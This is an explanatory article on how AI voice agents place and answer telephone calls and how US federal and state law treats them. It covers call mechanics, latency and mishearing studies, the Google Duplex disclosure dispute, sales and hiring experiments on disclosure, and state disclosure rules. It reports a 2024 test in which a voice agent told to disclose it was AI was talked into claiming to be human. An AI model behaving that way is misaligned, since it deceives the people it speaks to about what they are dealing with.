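# Regulating AI voice agents that place and receive telephone calls

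## How an AI voice agent makes a telephone call, and who is involved

An AI voice agent is a program that processes speech, generates replies and speaks them in a synthetic voice during a live telephone call, without a person choosing the words. It can answer questions that nobody scripted, whereas older automated systems play the same recorded message to whoever picks up or offer a fixed menu of options. Businesses use agents to call customers and to answer customers' calls, and by late 2026 several consumer assistants could place calls for their users. Much of the law on such calls is far older than this technology. Congress wrote the main US statute in 1991 with automatic diallers and recorded messages in mind.

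An outbound call is one that the agent places. An inbound call is one that somebody else places and the agent answers. Five sample calls, four of them outbound, cover most of the situations that the law has to deal with:

- The booking call: a personal assistant phones a restaurant to reserve a table for its user.
- The reminder call: a clinic's agent phones a patient's mobile about tomorrow's appointment.
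- The sales call: an agent phones a mobile to sell insurance.
- The order call: a customer phones a pizzeria, and an agent answers and takes the order.
- The fraud call: a voice that sounds like a relative asks for money urgently. The fraudster has cloned the voice, which means producing speech that sounds like a particular real person from samples of that person's voice.

### From the clinic's computer to the patient's mobile

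The reminder call begins when the clinic's software sends a request over the internet to OpenAI, whose GPT-Live model can hold telephone conversations. According to the steps OpenAI publishes for developers, the request contains the patient's number, written instructions for the agent, a choice of voice, login details for an internet telephony provider, and the number to give that provider as the caller's. The provider, a company such as Twilio, connects internet calls to the ordinary telephone network. OpenAI and the provider set up, transfer and end the call through a common protocol called SIP (Session Initiation Protocol).

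The provider then puts the call onto the network and the patient's mobile rings. The clinic's software gets one notice when the phone rings and another when somebody answers. The phone can ring for at most three minutes, and a conversation can last at most two hours. Every request places a new call, so OpenAI warns developers not to retry automatically when a request seems to have failed. The patient could then get a second call, which could increase the damages under a law that sets them per call.

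In the order call, the customer dials the pizzeria's number, the telephony provider routes the call to the model company, and the model company notifies the pizzeria's server. According to *Connect to OpenAI*, a guide from the telephony provider Callr, the server must accept each call and specify the model and its instructions before OpenAI's model can answer. Someone at the business, or a contractor, has therefore decided in advance that a machine will answer.

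Either kind of call can be transferred to a person. If the patient asks for the receptionist, the clinic's software sends a transfer request. According to *OpenAI Realtime SIP Integration*, a guide from another provider, Bandwidth, the model company passes that request to the telephony provider, which connects the patient to a human agent. The transfer happens only if the deployer has built that feature and has somebody free to take the call.

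### Hearing, replying and taking turns

Two designs are in use for the conversation itself. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the patient's words into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. If the patient asks for Thursday instead, the language model may first have to query the clinic's calendar, a step engineers call a tool call. The other design uses a single speech model that takes in and produces audio. GPT-Live, for example, can listen while it speaks, and it passes harder reasoning and tool calls to a text model. Most practical systems were still cascades in February 2026, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Builders like cascades because they can replace each part separately, but the delays of the parts add up.

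A cascade also needs a way to tell that the patient has finished speaking. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes a common method, in which a detector waits for silence and then passes the turn to the agent. If the required silence is too short, the agent interrupts whenever the patient stops to think, but lengthening it makes the patient wait for a reply after every sentence.

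People can wait longer for a voice agent's answer than vendors' published figures suggest. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) timed three agents from the listener's side, two cascades and GPT-Live. Each agent negotiated freight rates in Spanish in 77 calls with a program that played recordings of a trucker's lines. The median wait for a real answer was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for the cascades and 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, and a tool call added about another second. Between people, the most common gap is at most a fifth of a second. OpenAI's published figure for GPT-Live is 0.8 seconds. By its own timestamps, the model began its answer about that fast, and most of the remaining wait was the audio's trip through OpenAI's service and back. The test did not use the telephone network, which would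 have added some delay.

So a careful listener can probably still recognise many agents by the pause, although GPT-Live sometimes covers it with a "let me check".

Misunderstanding was a bigger problem than speed in that experiment. All three agents got few words wrong overall (between 1.5% and 6%), but the two cascades misheard about 13% of the sums of money, compared with 3% for GPT-Live. When the trucker corrected himself from 18,000 to 18,500 pesos, the cascades usually carried on with 18,000. In another 15 calls per agent, the program spoke over the agent with sounds like "ok" that people make to show they are listening. One cascade registered a deal straight after such an "ok" in three calls, the other in two, and GPT-Live in none.

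In one of those calls, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began to offer sixteen thousand and something, heard "ok", recorded an agreement at 16,500 and hung up. Its log showed a complete offer, ending in a question about whether the two sides agreed, followed by the trucker's "ok", but the agent had spoken only the first words of that message aloud. The counts are small and come from one recorded speaker and software on its default settings, and Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test them statistically. They still show that an agent's transcript can contain a yes to a question the agent never spoke aloud, which complicates any rule that depends on what a person agreed to by telephone.

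### The parties to a call

A call from an AI voice agent usually involves several companies. In the sales call, the insurer is the deployer, the business or person on whose behalf the agent speaks. The insurer may rent the agent from a platform, a company that supplies voice agent software to deployers, and the platform may rent its language model from another company. The originating provider is the telephone company that first puts the call onto the network. The receiving provider serves the called party, the person or business whose telephone rings. Intermediate carriers may carry the call between the two providers, and *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) points out that these need not be in the same country.

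Each company in this chain knows something different about the call. The insurer knows why it is calling and whether the called party agreed to it. The platform is well placed to keep the instructions and the transcript. The originating provider knows which customer is paying. The receiving provider knows the least, although it is the only company in the chain that the called party has chosen. It has only the calling number, which may be false because the telephone network developed without any check on these numbers and the system of cryptographic signatures added later has gaps.

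In a call to book a restaurant, by contrast, the deployer is a private person and the platform is one of the largest companies in the world. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) compares the services available in mid-November 2026. Meta's assistant Muse phones US businesses for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. Google's Call for Me, available on Pixel phones in the United States, phones businesses from the user's own number. Grok Bot also calls private individuals who have consented, and the startup Instinct offers calls through its Concierge service. Anthropic's Claude can place calls only through connectors that other companies supply.

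The services differ in how much the user controls. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* that when Call for Me launched in September, the user could read a live transcript and take over the conversation at any point. CALL-E, an add-on that lets ChatGPT, Muse and other assistants use the telephone, asks the user to approve the plan for each call, according to its maker's press release, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

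Users are less involved in calls made through Google's search engine, where one request can lead Google to phone several businesses they have never heard of. In one service, a shopper answers a few questions about a product, and Google phones relevant local shops and sends back a summary (Google, 2025). A related service calls several nearby salons, garages or similar businesses to ask about prices and availability. Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026) reported that Google would extend its calls for categories such as home repair and pet care across the United States over the summer, with Canada to follow during 2026.

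### What calls cost and how many there are

OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live, billed by the second, plus extra for the text model and its tools. For carrying calls, Twilio listed $0.014 a minute in October 2026 for calls to most US numbers and $0.0085 a minute for calls received on a local number. An outbound call therefore costs at least $0.064 a minute, and a two-minute reminder costs about $0.13 before the text model's charges. Platforms that bundle these services charge more. Retell AI's *Full Transparency*, an undated price list with older language models such as GPT-4o, gives a range of $0.07 to $0.31 a minute, depending mostly on the model and voice. In *Average cost per minute for AI voice agents built on Retell*, a thread on the company's user forum, a builder with several clients put the average at around $0.17.

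Figures on use are much harder to find than good figures on price, and the available ones come mainly from sellers. AI Rudder, the Singapore-based maker of CALL-E, says it is behind more than 80 billion "AI calls", a phrase that could include many calls made without a conversational agent. OpenAI says its own agent resolves 75% of calls to its English-language support line without human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails* (2026). OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) names Yelp as a customer whose agent answers calls about reservations and food orders. These reports are evidence that agents do real work on the telephone, but they do not give the share of all calls that agents handle.

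The nearest independent figure counts all robocalls, including every recorded message and school closure notice, so it is a poor measure of how many calls AI agents make. US consumers received an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, the most since at least 2019, according to the consumer group figures that Altwlkany and colleagues cite. That volume does explain the attitude of US regulators, since unwanted calls are the largest source of consumer complaints to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks.

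### The Telephone Consumer Protection Act in outline

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) is the main US law on automated calls. It forbids callers to use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile and home telephones without the called party's prior express consent, except in emergencies and certain exempt cases. It also restricts automatic dialling equipment. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules require this consent to be in writing for telemarketing calls. The Act does not mention AI, but the FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

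Whether the Act applies depends partly on the direction of the call. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a proposal for further rules, states that the existing restriction covers only calls that a caller makes or initiates, not technology that answers inbound calls. The Act therefore does not cover the pizzeria's agent in the order call. The reminder and sales calls are covered because both go to mobiles. The booking call is covered only if the restaurant uses a mobile number, because the artificial-voice rule does not apply to ordinary business landlines.

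The FCC can fine callers who break the Act, state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and the people who received the calls can sue for themselves. Most of the Act's deterrent effect comes from suits by call recipients. A plaintiff can recover $500 for each violation without proving any financial loss, or the actual loss if it is greater, and a court may raise the $500 award to as much as $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. Because plaintiffs can combine their claims in a class action and the Act doesn't cap the total, these small awards can add up to a large liability.

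Suppose the insurer's agent makes one sales call to each of 10,000 people's mobiles without valid consent. At $500 per unlawful call the insurer owes $5 million, and at $1,500 it owes $15 million. If each call lasts two minutes, the calls cost about $1,280 at the GPT-Live and Twilio rates, plus the charge for the text model, or $6,200 at the top of Retell AI's range. For a company with assets and a known address, a mistake about consent therefore costs hundreds or thousands of times more than the calls. This liability does little to deter whoever places the fraud call, because the victim would first have to find out who that was.

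## Is it deceptive for a machine to sound human? The restaurant-booking calls

The best-known dispute about humanlike telephone agents began with two booking calls. On 8 May 2018 Google announced Duplex, a system that could phone businesses for users of its Google Assistant. At the company's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. The agent asked the restaurant for a table "for next Wednesday, uh, the 7th", according to the transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Google's AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018). When the employee answered that it was not too busy and that four people could come, the agent replied, "Oooh, I gotcha."

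Google's engineers made Duplex say "uh" on purpose. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that the system added such sounds when it joined very different pieces of speech or needed time to process, much as people do while they gather their thoughts. In Google's user studies, conversations with these hesitations sounded more familiar and natural. Duplex could also answer a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second by skipping its slower models, and the engineers sometimes made it wait longer than necessary before replying to a complicated sentence. It could converse this way only in the few kinds of call for which Google had trained it.

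Leviathan and Matias were much less specific about disclosure. They called transparency a key part of a good experience and wanted businesses to understand the intent of the call, but they did not promise that the agent would identify itself as a machine. They said Google would experiment with the right approach over the coming months.

The audience cheered the recordings, but many people outside the hall were angry because the employees on the line apparently had no idea that they were talking to software, as Fortune (2018) reported. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and accused Google of adding the hesitations "to deceive the human on the other end". In a comment that appears in ISPR's *Google's new voice bot sounds, um, maybe too real*, Tufekci also argued that as machines improve at human tasks, society needs "reliable signals" to distinguish them from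 people. Thomas King of Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab told reporters that Google's experiments appeared designed to deceive, because their main question was "can you distinguish this from a real person?", in remarks that The Canary (2018) quoted.

On 10 May, Google's executives still had no clear answer on whether such software should have to identify itself, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). The same day, the company promised to design Duplex "with disclosure built-in".

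### The rollout, and the people behind some of the calls

Google released Duplex in four places in November 2018 and extended it to 43 states the following March, according to *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019). Google left out seven states, including Texas and Minnesota, and told Fortune (2019) that it wanted to respect state and local laws. Businesses could opt out. The promised disclosure did not appear in the calls right away. One of the earliest calls, recorded by the technology site VentureBeat, raised new concerns about transparency, The Verge reported in *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018).

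*Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (The New York Times, 2019) later reported that people were placing many of the calls. Google confirmed that a person started about 25% of Duplex calls and intervened in about 15% of those the software started, so people took part in roughly 36% of all calls. The newspaper's reporters managed four bookings, and human callers made three of them. Google said that it used people when, for example, it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations or suspected that the user was a spammer.

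One of the human callers, a man with an Irish accent, phoned the Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California. The restaurant's telephone displayed "Google Assistant", which gave the waiter good reason to think the caller was a robot. When asked if he was one, the man laughed and truthfully said no.

Software handled the entire fourth call, to the nearby Bowl'd Korean Rice Bar. The agent introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, then used the same pauses and "ums" as in the demonstration. When the manager, Jin Park, asked whether any children were coming, it replied, "I'm actually booking on behalf of a client, so I'm not too sure." Park was impressed. Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* later reported more than a million completed bookings, presumably including those made by human callers.

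### Google's calls in late 2026

Duplex is now part of Tasks, the feature of Google's Gemini assistant that carries out errands. Google made Tasks free in six countries on 17 November 2026 and added calls to businesses, as Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*. For now, only adults in the United States can use the calling feature, and only to call verified US businesses.

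Google once trained a separate dialogue model for each kind of call, but its current system runs on Gemini 4 models, according to Faisal's *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (2026). The current system can work from a written description of the errand. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) describes the steps. Before the call, Gemini shows the user the number and the information it will share, and the user can add, for example, that half past seven would do instead of seven. The restaurant then hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. If the restaurant requests something outside the plan, the agent ends the call and reports back to the user. It cannot give a card number, so a restaurant that wants a deposit has to get it from the diner.

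Google's other calling services also identify themselves. Oberoi reported that Call for Me, on Pixel phones, opens by introducing itself as an AI assistant calling on somebody's behalf. Google's calls for people using its search engine include a similar announcement, and an employee can stop them permanently by saying something like "please stop calling my business". Google's help page for businesses still excludes five states from these calls: Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. All five were on the 2019 list, which also included Kentucky and Texas.

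So the company at the centre of the dispute did what its critics asked. Some other deployers have not, and it is still worth discussing in detail whether they should.

### Deception and natural speech

Deceiving people means causing or sustaining a false belief in them, either intentionally or knowing that this is likely. A stricter definition counts only intentional acts. Neither definition requires software to have intentions. Google's staff chose the voice, hesitations and opening words of a Duplex call, so the definitions apply to what they intended or foresaw.

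A voice sounds natural because of its rhythm, intonation and timing, and it can do so without deceiving anyone. Park had heard the agent introduce itself as an automated service and still found it "like a real person talking". The restaurant also knew beforehand that reporters were testing Duplex. A flat, robotic voice can also deceive, as it would if the agent in the sales call quoted a false price for the insurance.

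Hesitations are harder to classify because they have two effects. An "uh" during processing lets the listener know that an answer is coming, which is true and useful. In 2018 it was also strong evidence that the speaker was human, since few people had ever heard a machine hesitate. Google said it wanted to make the conversation comfortable. If the receptionist would have been just as comfortable knowing that the caller was a machine, her mistake was a side effect, and the call was not deceptive on the strict definition. But if she was comfortable because she thought the caller was a person, her false belief was the means to Google's aim and therefore part of what Google intended. The user studies cannot show which was the case, because they measured only how the conversations sounded.

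The demonstration calls were deceptive under the wider definition, whatever their purpose, because engineers who had worked that hard on humanlike speech almost certainly foresaw that people would take it for human. The wider definition also fits the problem better, because the receptionist is equally mistaken whether the engineers intended the mistake or only foresaw it.

An agent can also deceive with true statements. At Bowl'd, the remark about booking for a client was harmless because of the introduction before it. Without it, the same words would have suggested that the caller was a secretary or concierge. Requiring agents to answer truthfully when asked whether they are machines would not help much here, since someone who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

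### The argument for disclosure, tried on a booking

The case for telling the restaurant rests on three claims of fact and one moral claim:

1. Without a disclosure, the person who answers will believe that a human is calling.
2. That belief matters to them.
3. The caller could easily correct it.
4. Anyone who causes a false belief that matters to somebody else, and could easily correct it, should do so.

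Few people would reject the moral claim in this form, so most of the disagreement is about the facts.

The claim about what the listener believes was true in 2018 but has become weaker. A defence of Duplex in Scientific American predicted that receptionists would get used to such calls, as people got used to Siri and automated menus. Someone who regularly hears from machines no longer assumes that an unfamiliar voice is human. Many agents also still pause before they answer, which reveals that they are machines. When an agent doesn't announce itself, some employees are probably now unsure whether the caller is human, rather than convinced that it is.

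Doubt about whether a caller is human also burdens human callers, though. The man with the Irish accent had to insist that he was not a robot. Tufekci's point about reliable signals is stronger here than the complaint about any single call. If every legitimate agent identified itself, an employee could usually assume that a caller who didn't was a person. The signal would still fail against fraudsters, who have every reason not to disclose that they are using a machine.

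Whether the belief matters to the restaurant is more contested. The restaurant gets the same diners and the same money whoever books the table. That is a good argument about the booking itself, and an even better one when the call is only about opening hours. But the employee also has to conduct the conversation, and it helps to know that the caller is a machine. There is no point in asking an agent for a card number, or in trying to talk it into an outdoor table that its user has ruled out. In the freight negotiations described earlier, cascade agents misheard about one sum of money in eight, so an employee who knows that a machine is calling has good reason to repeat the time and the number of guests. An employee who doesn't know also has no reason to use the opt-out.

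Other possible harms depend less on the false belief that the caller is human. The Verge worried in 2018 that people who never speak to the restaurant would find it easier to reschedule constantly or not turn up. Leviathan and Matias expected the reverse, since an agent could remind customers of their appointments and let them cancel easily. Neither side offered data. If no-shows did rise, disclosure would not prevent them, although it would let a restaurant ask for a deposit on the bookings most at risk. Liam Lytton, a search consultant whom Retail Insider interviewed, pointed out that software "is not charmed by a friendly receptionist", so an employee who is being friendly to win a customer may want to know when the caller is software.

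These interests are real but small, roughly in proportion to a duty that one sentence can fulfil. They are much larger in some other calls. Schenck (2026), in *Forget booking restaurant reservations*, found signs that Google may let Gemini phone a user's friends and family to pass on news or ask questions. A mother who gets such a call cares about whether her son is on the line as well as about the news, so it isn't enough to reply that the message is the same whoever delivers it.

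Announcing that the caller is a machine takes perhaps three seconds and costs about a third of a cent at the GPT-Live and Twilio rates. Making sure that the right person hears it is a little harder, because restaurants are noisy and a waiter may hand the telephone to the manager halfway through. An agent that announces itself only at the start can therefore leave the person who takes the booking believing that the caller is human. It could repeat the announcement when a new voice comes on the line, but only if it recognises the change.

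The larger drawback is that people may hang up. A restaurant has a commercial reason to stay on the line, and The Decoder notes that a business which opts out of Google's calls could put itself at a disadvantage if they become common. The risk is more serious for a caller who wants to sell something, and large experiments on real calls provide some evidence on how serious it is.

### What field experiments found

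In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in Asia to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They also varied whether and when the customer learned that the caller was a machine, as Document Media reported. Chatbots that did not disclose this sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. By these figures, a chatbot that would have made 100 sales without disclosure would make about 20 with disclosure at the start, roughly as many as an inexperienced worker.

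Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the machine was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it performed as well as the best salespeople when customers didn't know what it was. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to a prejudice against machines.

Companies can cite this finding as evidence that disclosure loses them money. It is also some of the best evidence that listeners care whether they are talking to a human, because a large share of those who would have bought from a supposed human declined to buy from a machine. Anyone who defends nondisclosure has to argue that these customers were wrong to care, and that because of disclosure they turned down something they would have been glad to have. That may be true of some of them. Data on purchases and call lengths can't settle the question, because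 a customer who buys is not necessarily better off.

Luo and colleagues also found that late disclosure softens the effect, and they present this as good news for companies. It is much less attractive for customers, because if the announcement comes after the sale, it protects the seller's revenue by coming too late for the customer to use. Timing therefore matters as much as wording in any duty to disclose.

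The experiment is also old. Its software made rigid calls and could not hold an open conversation, and the customers had little experience of anything better. Prior experience with AI reduced the penalty even then, so the penalty has probably shrunk as more people have used AI.

A far more recent experiment, described in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), gives the opposite impression. The researchers worked with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible for random assignment, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The researchers assigned 53,660 of these directly to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and most of the rest could choose between the two. The agent, Anna AI, identified itself as artificial at the start of every interview.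 Human recruiters then reviewed the interviews and made all the hiring decisions.

The disclosed agent did better than the recruiters, who had predicted it would do worse. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received job offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired from the AI group were no less productive.

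Applicants did not seem to mind the AI much. They rated the interviews about equally, although they found the agent less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. Of those given a choice, 78% chose the AI. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. The gain in offers already reflects these problems, because it covers everyone in the two groups.

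Jabarian and Henkel cannot show the full effect of disclosure, since every applicant was told that the agent was a machine. The 5% who walked away are the visible part of that effect, and an undisclosed agent might have done even better. The applicants had also applied for a job and knew that a person would decide, so they had good reason to put up with an interviewer they might otherwise have hung up on. All of them dealt with a single recruitment firm, where Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post after the study ended.

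Debt collection is harder for an AI agent because it has to persuade people to pay. According to Jabarian and Henkel's summary, Choi and co-authors (2025) found AI less effective at this than human callers. This result alone does not show whether borrowers resisted because they knew they were talking to a machine or because it argued less well, so it does not measure how much disclosure reduces an agent's effectiveness.

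None of these experiments involved a restaurant. The booking call resembles the job interview more than the sales call, because the person who answers usually wants the business. That suggests the announcements would lose closer to a few percent of calls than four fifths, but this is only an analogy. Google could measure the loss far better by randomly varying the wording and timing of its announcements and counting completed bookings. GeekRadar points out that Google's engineering account of the new service doesn't give a success rate for noisy restaurants.

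Sales calls give companies the strongest incentive not to disclose that the caller is a machine. Even if disclosure now reduces sales by only half as much as Luo and colleagues measured, a seller that discloses would lose about 40% of its sales to a rival that does not. Honest sellers would therefore benefit from a rule that binds everybody, which is an argument for legislation rather than for leaving disclosure to each company.

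### People who need a synthetic voice

Some people cannot easily make a telephone call in their own voice. Leviathan and Matias suggested that Duplex could help users with impaired hearing and users who do not speak the local language, and people with speech disabilities have at least as strong a claim to such help. A broad rule against humanlike synthetic voices would hurt all of them. A duty to disclose is less sweeping, but its effect on them depends on who words the disclosure.

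Suppose a man who cannot speak types each sentence, and a device reads it aloud to the restaurant. The employee correctly believes that a person is calling, so the argument for disclosure does not apply, and announcing that an AI is calling would itself mislead the employee. The man may prefer to mention the device, if only to explain the pauses, but a rule requiring this would force him to reveal a disability in order to book a table.

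If he instead hands the whole errand to an agent, the employee's belief would be false, and the argument applies as it does to any other user. The agent does not have to explain why he is using it. But hang-ups would hurt him more than most people, because he cannot call back himself. An opening that gives his name and says the agent is calling for him might reduce hang-ups, though these experiments did not test that wording.

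On some calls, software drafts each reply and the user approves it with a tap. The user has chosen the words in the sense of being able to reject them, but after the tenth tap may no longer be reading them closely. If a disclosure rule depends on whether a person or a machine is speaking, it is unclear how the rule would apply to such a call.

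## Legal duties to say that the speaker is a machine

No US federal law requires every AI voice agent to identify itself as a machine. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026. The general federal ban on deceptive business practices does cover some undisclosed agents. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that a company selling something must disclose a chatbot if customers do not expect one and the fact is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or how they deal with it. A regulator could use evidence like the sales experiment described earlier, in which early disclosure cut purchases by about 80%, but would have to show that the fact was material in the calls in question.

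Several states have more specific rules. They differ on which calls they cover, who must make the disclosure, when it must come and what happens to a company that leaves it out. Small differences in wording matter a great deal, and two of the best-known rules, both Californian, probably do not cover most AI voice agents.

### Which calls the state laws cover

California's 2018 bot law, section 17941 of its Business and Professions Code, forbids anyone to mislead a person about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so bring about a sale or influence a vote. The law covers only bots that communicate "online", which it defines as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). A sales call to an ordinary mobile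 doesn't obviously appear on any of these, even if it travels partly over the internet. A plaintiff would also have to prove the intent to mislead and its purpose, which DLA Piper thinks would often be hard.

AB 410, the bill the committee was analysing, proposed to drop the conditions about intent, sales and votes. As introduced, it still defined a bot as an automated online account.

California also regulates telephone calls made with an "automatic dialing-announcing device", equipment that dials stored or random numbers and can play a prerecorded message. Before the device plays anything, a person must speak to the called party in an "unrecorded, natural voice" (current text in Public.Law, *Public Utilities Code section 2874*). That person must state the nature of the call and the business's contact details, and ask whether the called party agrees to hear the message. Since January 2025,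 when the amendment AB 2905 took effect, the person must also disclose whether the message uses an artificial voice.

The legislator who introduced AB 2905 presented it as a way to protect Californians from AI scam calls. But in *AB 2905* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the bill to affect only lawful callers, because fraudsters would ignore it. The committee also noted that the devices it regulates play prerecorded messages by definition. The bill therefore did nothing about scammers who converse with their victims in real time, and by the same reasoning it does not cover an honest AI voice agent that composes its replies during the call.

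Some deployers, however, may store the agent's opening line as an audio clip, so that every call starts with exactly the same approved words. This clip might well be the disclosure that the speaker is a machine. Because the equipment then plays a prerecorded message, a court might decide that section 2874 applies. If so, a human would have to introduce the agent on every call, which would remove most of the reason for using one. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to notification of robocalls that use an artificial voice* (2026), a bill introduced as H.829, copies the Californian wording, including the reference to prerecorded messages.

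Maine's law fits voice agents much better. It took effect on 23 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) defines chatbots to include programs that simulate conversation through "textual or aural communications". A business may not use such a program in trade with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business clearly notifies the consumer that it isn't. The law covers agents that answer calls as well as those that place them. Its main weakness is that it refers only to consumers, while many calls go to people at work.

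According to DLA Piper, New Jersey requires a disclosure when someone uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate. That rule does not cover the reminder call, and it may not cover the sales call if insurance does not count as merchandise. Utah's main rule covers sellers who use generative AI in consumer transactions, and a stricter rule covers regulated occupations.

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 639* (2026), enacted as Act 559, imposes a disclosure duty on telephone campaign communications made with AI that use the voice of a public figure. The definition of a public figure is broad and includes people who are not widely known but have come to the forefront of a public controversy. A campaign that uses an invented voice has no duty to disclose under this provision, however human the voice sounds.

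Most of the other new state AI laws have a different focus. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported at the end of April that 13 states had passed or substantially changed AI laws since its previous update, on subjects from companion chatbots to health insurance. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* reports that many of the companion chatbot laws exempt customer service. These laws could still cover some telephone agents. New York's applies to systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A care company's agent that calls an elderly customer every morning and asks how she slept after yesterday's bad news might qualify, even if the company considers it a reminder service.

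Pennsylvania's new telemarketing law is mainly about consent. It took effect on 18 October 2026, according to Convoso's *Pennsylvania Telemarketing Law Takes Effect October 18, 2026* (2026). The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Pennsylvania Strengthens Telemarketing Protections* (2026) explains that the law's definition of a robocall now includes artificial voices as well as recordings. An agent that says it is a machine can still break this law if the person called never agreed to the call.

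Bills to create a general duty of disclosure have often failed. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows selected bills in five large states, and by 3 August it listed no enacted law in its consumer protection category. Illinois had rejected or dropped several disclosure bills, and Massachusetts at least two. One of the Massachusetts bills would also have given conversations with a company's chatbot the same legal force as those with its employees, which would have mattered to customers whose orders a voice agent misheard.

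### Who has to disclose it, and when

Except for section 2874, these laws generally let the agent make the disclosure itself. The duty falls on the business or person using the agent, who must make sure the disclosure is spoken.

The Maine Legislature's *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the business to notify the consumer clearly but, as Wiley Connect points out, does not specify when in the conversation or how often. Disclosing just after the customer has agreed to buy would be a poor way to comply, but a seller who knows that late disclosure loses fewer sales has a reason to try it. New Jersey and Louisiana avoid this problem by requiring the disclosure at the start.

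Utah's rule for ordinary sales is weaker. Since May 2025, sellers have had to disclose the AI only if the consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. "Am I talking to a real person?" presumably qualifies, but a seller could argue that "You sound like a robot" isn't a request. The rule also doesn't help customers who never suspect that the speaker is a machine, since they have no reason to ask.

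Disclosure when asked also depends on the agent answering truthfully. The Californian committee's analysis of AB 410 describes a 2024 test by the magazine WIRED, in which an agent from the company Bland AI played a caller from a dermatology office. It had been instructed to disclose that it was AI, but it was easily talked into claiming to be human. That software is old now, but a deployer can't comply with Utah's law just by instructing an agent to disclose and never checking what it says when somebody asks.

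Utah gives sellers a reason to volunteer the information, because they can avoid penalties for failing to answer such a request if the AI has disclosed what it is "at the outset of and throughout the interaction". That is easy in a chat window, where a label can stay on the screen. On a telephone call, the agent would have to repeat itself, and it isn't clear how often. For a two-minute pizza order, one announcement at the start and a reminder before the total would seem reasonable.

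The stricter rule covers people in regulated occupations when more is at stake, for example if the conversation deals with sensitive personal details or with a legal, medical or financial service. The disclosure must be prominent and made even if nobody asks, and DLA Piper adds that it must come at the start. A clinic's agent that discusses a patient's symptoms is a likely example. Sales calls are harder to classify because an insurance seller may well ask about health and income, but the stricter rule applies only if Utah regulates the seller's occupation for this purpose.

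### What a breach costs

The penalties vary even more than the duties. California's bot law had no enforcement mechanism of its own when the Assembly committee considered adding one in 2025, although the state's general law against unlawful business practices could partly substitute for one. In Maine, a breach violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, and a plaintiff does not have to prove that the failure to disclose misled or injured anyone, according to DLA Piper. That makes Maine's duty easier to enforce than the federal ban on deception, where the difficult part is usually proving materiality.

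Louisiana's Board of Ethics can fine a violator up to $2,500, and up to $5,000 for a second or later violation. The new provisions do not specify whether every call is a separate violation. If a campaign phones 10,000 voters with a clone of the governor's voice and the board treats this as one violation, the maximum fine would be 25 cents a call. Under the Vermont bill, each call would be a separate violation, and each recipient could sue for at least $500. The same 10,000 calls could cost $5 million if every recipient sued. A knowing and wilful violator could also go to jail for up to 90 days.

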